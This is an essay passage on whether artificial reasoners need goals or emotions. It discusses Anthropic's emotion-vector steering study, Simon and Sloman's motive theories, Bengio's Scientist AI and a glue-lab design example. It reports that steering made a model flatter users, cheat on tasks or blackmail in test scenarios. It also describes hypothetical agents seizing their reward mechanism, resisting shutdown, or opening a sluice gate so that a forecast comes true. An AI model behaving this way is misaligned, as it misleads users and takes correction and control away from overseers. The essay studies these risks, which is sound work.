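Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for something similar inside a model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, and identified what was distinctive about the activity for each emotion. This gave them a pattern of numbers for each emotion, called a vector, which they could detect in the model's activity in other situations or add to it artificially.

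They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and ranked the activities using Elo, the chess rating system. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model was processing an activity raised that activity's score by 212 on average, enough to increase a 50% chance of being chosen over an alternative to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that normally accompanied preferred activities were also the ones that raised an activity's score when added.

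This is good evidence that the patterns affect how the model ranks activities, because the ranking changed when the researchers changed the patterns. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the patterns also affect behavior, including how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail in test scenarios. For instance, adding happy, loving or calm vectors made the model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and steering it away from those vectors made it harsher.

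Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, and the vectors differ from human emotions. The "afraid" vector is active when a story character or a user is afraid, so it needn't reflect an emotional state of the model's own. The vectors also seem to follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has had bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no comparable lasting state in the model, though it can look back at earlier text and reactivate the same pattern.

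A state that brief could affect which of two activities a model prefers, but it would have to keep recurring to sustain an inquiry. The preference experiments didn't test whether it does recur, or whether a model with more of the "calm" vector reasons for longer before it produces the end marker. They also provide little evidence about what starts reasoning, because the model chose only when asked, and only between activities the researchers had listed.

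## Whether an artificial reasoner can do without goals

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs didn't think as people do. Human thinking, he wrote, "begins in an intimate association with emotions and feelings" and serves many motives at once, whereas most programs of the time pursued a single goal from start to finish. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon agreed that this was a serious gap and tried to fill it with mechanisms that programmers already knew how to build. He was writing about people, but AI researchers later based designs for artificial agents on his theory.

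### Simon's queue and its interruptions

Simon assumed that the mind can do only a few things at a time, so its goals have to take turns. In his theory, this works as follows:

1. A need such as hunger produces a goal. If the mind is idle, it starts on the goal at once. Otherwise the goal usually waits in a queue.
2. The mind breaks the goal into smaller programs. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, a person repeatedly walks a block and crosses an intersection, and to walk a block she steps with her left foot and then her right.
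3. Each program ends when it has achieved its aim, achieved it well enough, run out of time, or tried a set of methods without success. He calls the last two "impatience" and "discouragement".
4. Meanwhile, another process watches for anything urgent, such as a loud noise, severe thirst or an alarming memory. It can set the current program aside and start a different one.

The queue works only if a person's needs take up a small part of her time and she feels each one early enough to meet it in turn. An animal that got hungry only an hour before starving would die before it got around to eating. Dangers that can't wait in the queue are handled by interruptions.

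Simon connects emotion with these interruptions. An interruption replaces the mind's current goals and often arouses the body, which produces a feeling. When the stone slid from under the walker's boot, she would have stopped thinking about the quarrel with her sister before her heart began to pound. On this theory, noticing comes before emotion, so something other than fear makes the first selection. This supports the answer to the charge that de Sousa's explanation is circular.

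The theory also explains why the experienced cook feels little emotion when she makes custard. Simon describes a beginner on a bicycle who keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. With practice, talking and balancing become parts of one program, interruptions become rarer, and the cyclist's emotions subside. The cook has presumably made watching for scorched milk part of making custard, so she notices the smell without emotion. Simon admits that his theory probably doesn't cover the emotion people feel when listening to music, which doesn't come from an interruption.

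Herbert Simon defines "motivation" as "that which controls attention at any given time". On this definition, thinking trivially needs motivation, because anything that controls attention counts, even a kitchen timer. On the narrower definition, only some of his mechanisms are motivational states. Impatience is a control rule, but the goal of finding food is a motivational state because it ranks eating above going hungry and keeps a person looking when the first cupboard is empty.

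If the queue were empty and nothing urgent happened, Simon's processor would have nothing to work on, but it might still learn something. Simon concluded from experiments on learning that animals can learn without any obvious reward, mostly when no unrelated need is pressing, and that they may learn about anything that catches their attention. A well-fed rat can therefore learn where a passage leads without wanting anything at the end of it.

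### A nursemaid for robot babies

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had moved into AI research, developed Simon's ideas with his colleague Monica Croucher. In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), they argued that emotions arise when motives interact with one another and with beliefs and perceptions. For example, the violation of one motive can disturb the thinking that another has started. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) explain in *Mental Perturbance* that, on this view, robots would have emotions as a by-product of mechanisms they needed anyway.

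Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, described how such mechanisms might work in a simulated nursery. A stationary machine, the nursemaid, looks after robot babies by sending instructions to simple robot nannies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery, or start hitting one another if an area gets crowded. Suppose the nursemaid is deciding how to spread out a crowd when a nanny reports that another baby's battery is low:

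1. A "motive generator" detects the problem and produces the goal of recharging the baby.
2. A quick, rough estimate of how important and urgent the goal is determines its "insistence".
3. A filter lets the goal reach the nursemaid's planning only if its insistence is above a threshold. The threshold rises when the nursemaid is busy with something important.
4. If the goal gets through, the nursemaid can assess its importance, urgency and cost more carefully. It can also check for opportunities, such as a nanny who is already near the charger.
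5. The nursemaid decides when to plan, makes a plan that may be incomplete, and instructs the nannies.

The filter has to be fast, so it makes mistakes. If it weighed every goal carefully, it would use up the attention it was meant to protect, as Dennett's R2D1 did by considering each fact before ignoring it. A goal can therefore keep getting through after the nursemaid has rejected it. Suppose no nanny can reach the baby in time. The nursemaid gives up on that baby, but the low battery keeps producing the same goal, which interrupts plans for babies the nursemaid could still save. Sloman would call this an emotional state, although nobody programmed the nursemaid to feel distress. His own example is a person in love, whose thoughts tend to return to the beloved. He counts this as an emotion even while an absorbing task keeps those thoughts out, because the tendency remains.

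Simon treats emotion as part of a system that helps an animal survive, while Sloman treats it as a side effect. Beaudoin and Sloman support the second view by pointing out that people often change their plans about very important things attentively but "coldly". In an online discussion, *Emotions*, Sloman (1990) added that *feeling* an emotion requires further mechanisms for monitoring oneself, and that states such as nausea require a body or a simulated one. But he thought that an intelligence with only a minimal body could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed.

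This is a plausible account of how emotions could arise in an agent that already has several motives and limited attention, but it doesn't show that a reasoner with no motives would acquire any.

Armstrong (2015) gives a reason to think that a reasoner needs some goals from the start. In *Motivated Value Selection*, he discusses agents that are supposed to learn what to value, and says that a blank slate "would have no motivation to do anything", including learn. But an agent given some initial values may avoid asking a question if it expects the answer to change them.

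Armstrong is right about an agent that has to decide to ask. But a language model learns during training without deciding to, because software adjusts its parameters so that it predicts text better. This kind of learning requires a process that changes the learner, but the learner needn't want the change.

### Explaining the world without acting on it

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system that has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who led the work, founded the non-profit LawZero in the same year to develop the idea. He and his co-authors worry about agents that learn by reward, which they compare to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear has grown up and realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, it has no reason to do the tricks. Similarly, a sufficiently capable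 agent might take control of the mechanism that records its rewards, and then try to stop anyone from switching it off.

Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict. One part, the world model, generates theories that might explain the data. The other, the inference machine, uses these theories to answer questions. In principle, it averages over them, giving more weight to those that are more probable:

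$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, theory}) \, P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data})$$

Suppose a man's blood pressure is still high although, according to his medical notes, he takes his tablets. The system gives a 30% probability to the theory that he takes them and they don't work, and 70% to the theory that he doesn't take them. A doctor asks whether his blood pressure would fall if a nurse gave him the tablets every day. If the chance is 10% on the first theory and 80% on the second, the answer is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 59%.

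The system has to treat the notes as evidence of what the man said, without assuming they are true. Bengio and colleagues think models that learn by imitating human text are weak at this, because predicting what people would say is different from working out what is true.

They argue that a system like this can also design experiments, and that it doesn't have to be an agent to do so. A standard method is to rank experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty:

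> expected information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after seeing the result

The doctor would learn nothing by asking the man again, because whichever theory is true, he will say that he takes his tablets. A perfectly reliable blood test for the drug would settle the matter, providing about 0.88 bits of information, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The system can recommend the test without preferring that the man get better, and the doctor decides whether to do it.

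Nobody can average over every possible theory, so the system also has to limit its computations. Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to approximate the answers. Much of the search for the theories that matter would then happen during training, as it does in language models. They say this training has one best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should make the system more accurate and safer.

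A system that ranks experiments only by information gain doesn't account for harm. The most informative way to find out whether a chemical is poisonous might be to give it to people. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. But the reasoner can do without its own concern about harm only because people decide what counts as harm and how much risk they will accept.

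### Tools and agents

People were arguing about designs like this more than a decade earlier. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a powerful AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps, for instance, works out and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. The driver can ignore the route if she sees that it goes through a flooded street.

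The writer Gwern Branwen replied with two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). One is economic: people want things done, and having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. A firm whose program trades shares by itself can respond before a competitor's trader has finished reading her program's advice.

Branwen also argues that agents are better at *thinking*. A system can learn and reason more efficiently if it can choose which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to try. These choices are actions, and the methods for learning to make them well are the same ones that produce agents. So developers who want the best tool will be under pressure to build an agent.

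Each argument has some evidence. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that leading AI companies are increasingly focused on building agents. In tests by Chvalovský and colleagues, the theorem prover Vampire solved about twice as many problems from the Mizar library when a network trained on similar problems chose the clauses, so choosing computations well can matter a great deal.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, bases a related argument on how the brain works. In his account, one part of the brain generates a thought, and other parts predict how well things will go if the person pursues it. The person continues with the thought if the prediction is favourable and drops it if it isn't, and the predictions gradually improve with experience. The mathematician with the strip of stamps might think of trying seven stamps, find the idea promising, and pursue it. The same process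 selects her actions, so she gets up to look for a longer strip for much the same reason that she keeps thinking about the stamps. Byrnes concludes that an AI built like a brain couldn't discover much unless it wanted to find things out.

The professor whose strokes left him without initiative or spontaneous thoughts is some evidence that the human brain works like this. But Byrnes's argument is about a particular design. Vampire's networks also score possible next steps, yet they have no tendency to seek anything out.

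### From choosing computations to opening sluice gates

The argument that good reasoning leads to goals about the world can be set out like this:

1. A reasoner with limited resources has to choose which computations to perform.
2. To choose well, it has to rank them by how much they are likely to improve its answers.
3. Things outside the reasoner can also improve its answers, such as faster computers or a world that is easier to predict.
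4. So a good enough reasoner will try to bring those things about.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Consider a program that forecasts the height of a river. It can simulate some stretches in more detail than others, and it picks those likely to reduce the uncertainty in its forecast the most. The program might rank these computations extremely well, but it can't rank opening a sluice gate, because its only options are stretches of river to simulate.

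Now suppose the developers let the program run any command on the river authority's computers, some of which control the gates, and reward it whenever a forecast turns out to be right. If it has predicted two metres and the river is heading for three, it can earn its reward by opening a gate. A program that learns this has a goal about the river. It can now act on the world and learn how its actions affect its score, which now depends on what happens to the river.

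Defenders of goal-free designs can therefore reply that developers should keep those three things out. Bengio and colleagues plan to do roughly this. Their training objective would not depend on the system's interactions with the world, and the system would carry no memory from one question to the next.

Even a program that only prints forecasts can change the events it predicts. When it predicts a flood, the authority opens the gates and the forecast turns out to be wrong. If the program keeps learning from its successes, it may come to favour forecasts that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues give the similar example of a prediction that influences an election. They propose asking what would happen in a world where the system doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything. This removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, but it makes forecasts harder to check, because if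 the authority always opens the gates after a warning, nobody sees how high the river would have risen.

Users can also supply a goal that the designers left out. Every morning, a salesman could ask a purely predictive system how likely a customer is to sign after receiving each of a thousand different emails, and have a short script send the one most likely to succeed. The predictive system still has no goal, but it and the script together form an agent that pursues sales and changes its methods when they fail.

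Branwen's economic argument is strongest here, because such a script is easy to write and profitable. The argument shows that people have strong incentives to give a reasoner goals, not that a reasoner must have them. Bengio and colleagues would probably agree, since they recommend their system partly as a guardrail for other people's agents.

### An odd measurement in a glue laboratory

Another drawback of a reasoner that only answers questions is that it may never ask one. Suppose an AI research assistant processes results from a laboratory that tests glue. At 40 degrees, nine samples each hold about 20 kilograms before they come apart, and the tenth holds 31. The sensor may have been loose, or someone may have accidentally made a much stronger glue. There are at least four ways to design the assistant.

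In the simplest design, a person chooses every question. The researcher asks for the average strength at each temperature, and the assistant correctly reports 21.1 kilograms for 40 degrees. Only she cares about making better glue. If she doesn't look at the individual readings, nobody will investigate the tenth sample. A Scientist AI could tell her how likely it was that the sensor was loose, but only if she thought to ask.

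A second design adds a fixed rule, for example to spend ten minutes investigating any reading more than a quarter above or below the average. The rule reflects what its writer was concerned about, perhaps years ago and for a different experiment. It catches the tenth sample but would miss ten samples that all held exactly 20.00 kilograms, which a person might find more suspicious because real samples vary.

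A third design learns from past projects to estimate the value of thinking further. Suppose it costs £1 to check the sensor's records, and a genuinely stronger glue would be worth £400 to the laboratory. If the assistant estimates a 5% chance that the check will reveal one, the expected gain is £20, and it should check. But if nearly every odd reading in its training came from a faulty sensor, it may estimate the chance at 0.1%. The expected gain is then 40p, less than the cost of the check, so the assistant ignores the reading. It is therefore most likely to miss discoveries that resemble past mistakes. The concern behind its estimates comes from the people who decided which results counted as valuable in training.

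The fourth design rewards curiosity by rewarding the assistant for improving its predictions. It examines the tenth sample without being told to, because the result differs from the 20 kilograms it predicted and it can learn from the difference. Its designers supplied this concern when they chose the reward, but the concern is with predictability rather than glue. The assistant would miss the importance of a predictable result, such as a fiftieth test showing that the new glue is still safe to use in a child's toy.

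Each of these designs can also continue for too long or stop too soon:

| Design | How it could run on | How it could stop too soon |
|---|---|---|
| A person sets every question | She asks for "anything unusual", and it lists thousands of tiny irregularities. | It reports the average without mentioning the tenth sample. |
| Fixed budget | It finds the loose sensor in the first minute and goes on checking for nine more. | Its time runs out just before it compares the sample with the mixing records. |
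| Learned value of thinking | It underestimates the cost of computing and keeps rechecking the same records. | Two checks would explain the reading together but neither would alone, so it judges each one worthless. |
| Curiosity reward | A passing lift shook the sensor, and it spends weeks learning to predict the lift. | Its predictions stop improving for a while, and it moves on before reaching the explanation. |

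Only the third design ties the length of the investigation to what the answer is worth to the laboratory, so it is the most useful of the four when its estimates are good. Its concern for the laboratory is still limited. If the assistant can choose only among checks on its records, it can rank outcomes for the laboratory but cannot act to produce a stronger glue.

The laboratory could also combine the designs, as Simon combined a queue with interruptions. The assistant would answer the researcher's questions in order while a separate process monitored the readings and alerted her to anything that might matter. She would then decide whether to pursue it. The assistant wouldn't have to want anything, but someone would have to set the threshold for an alert, as in the nursemaid's filter. She may stop reading the alerts if the threshold is so low that she gets forty a day, but if it is too high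 she never hears about the tenth sample. The best setting depends on how much she wants a stronger glue and what else she has to do.
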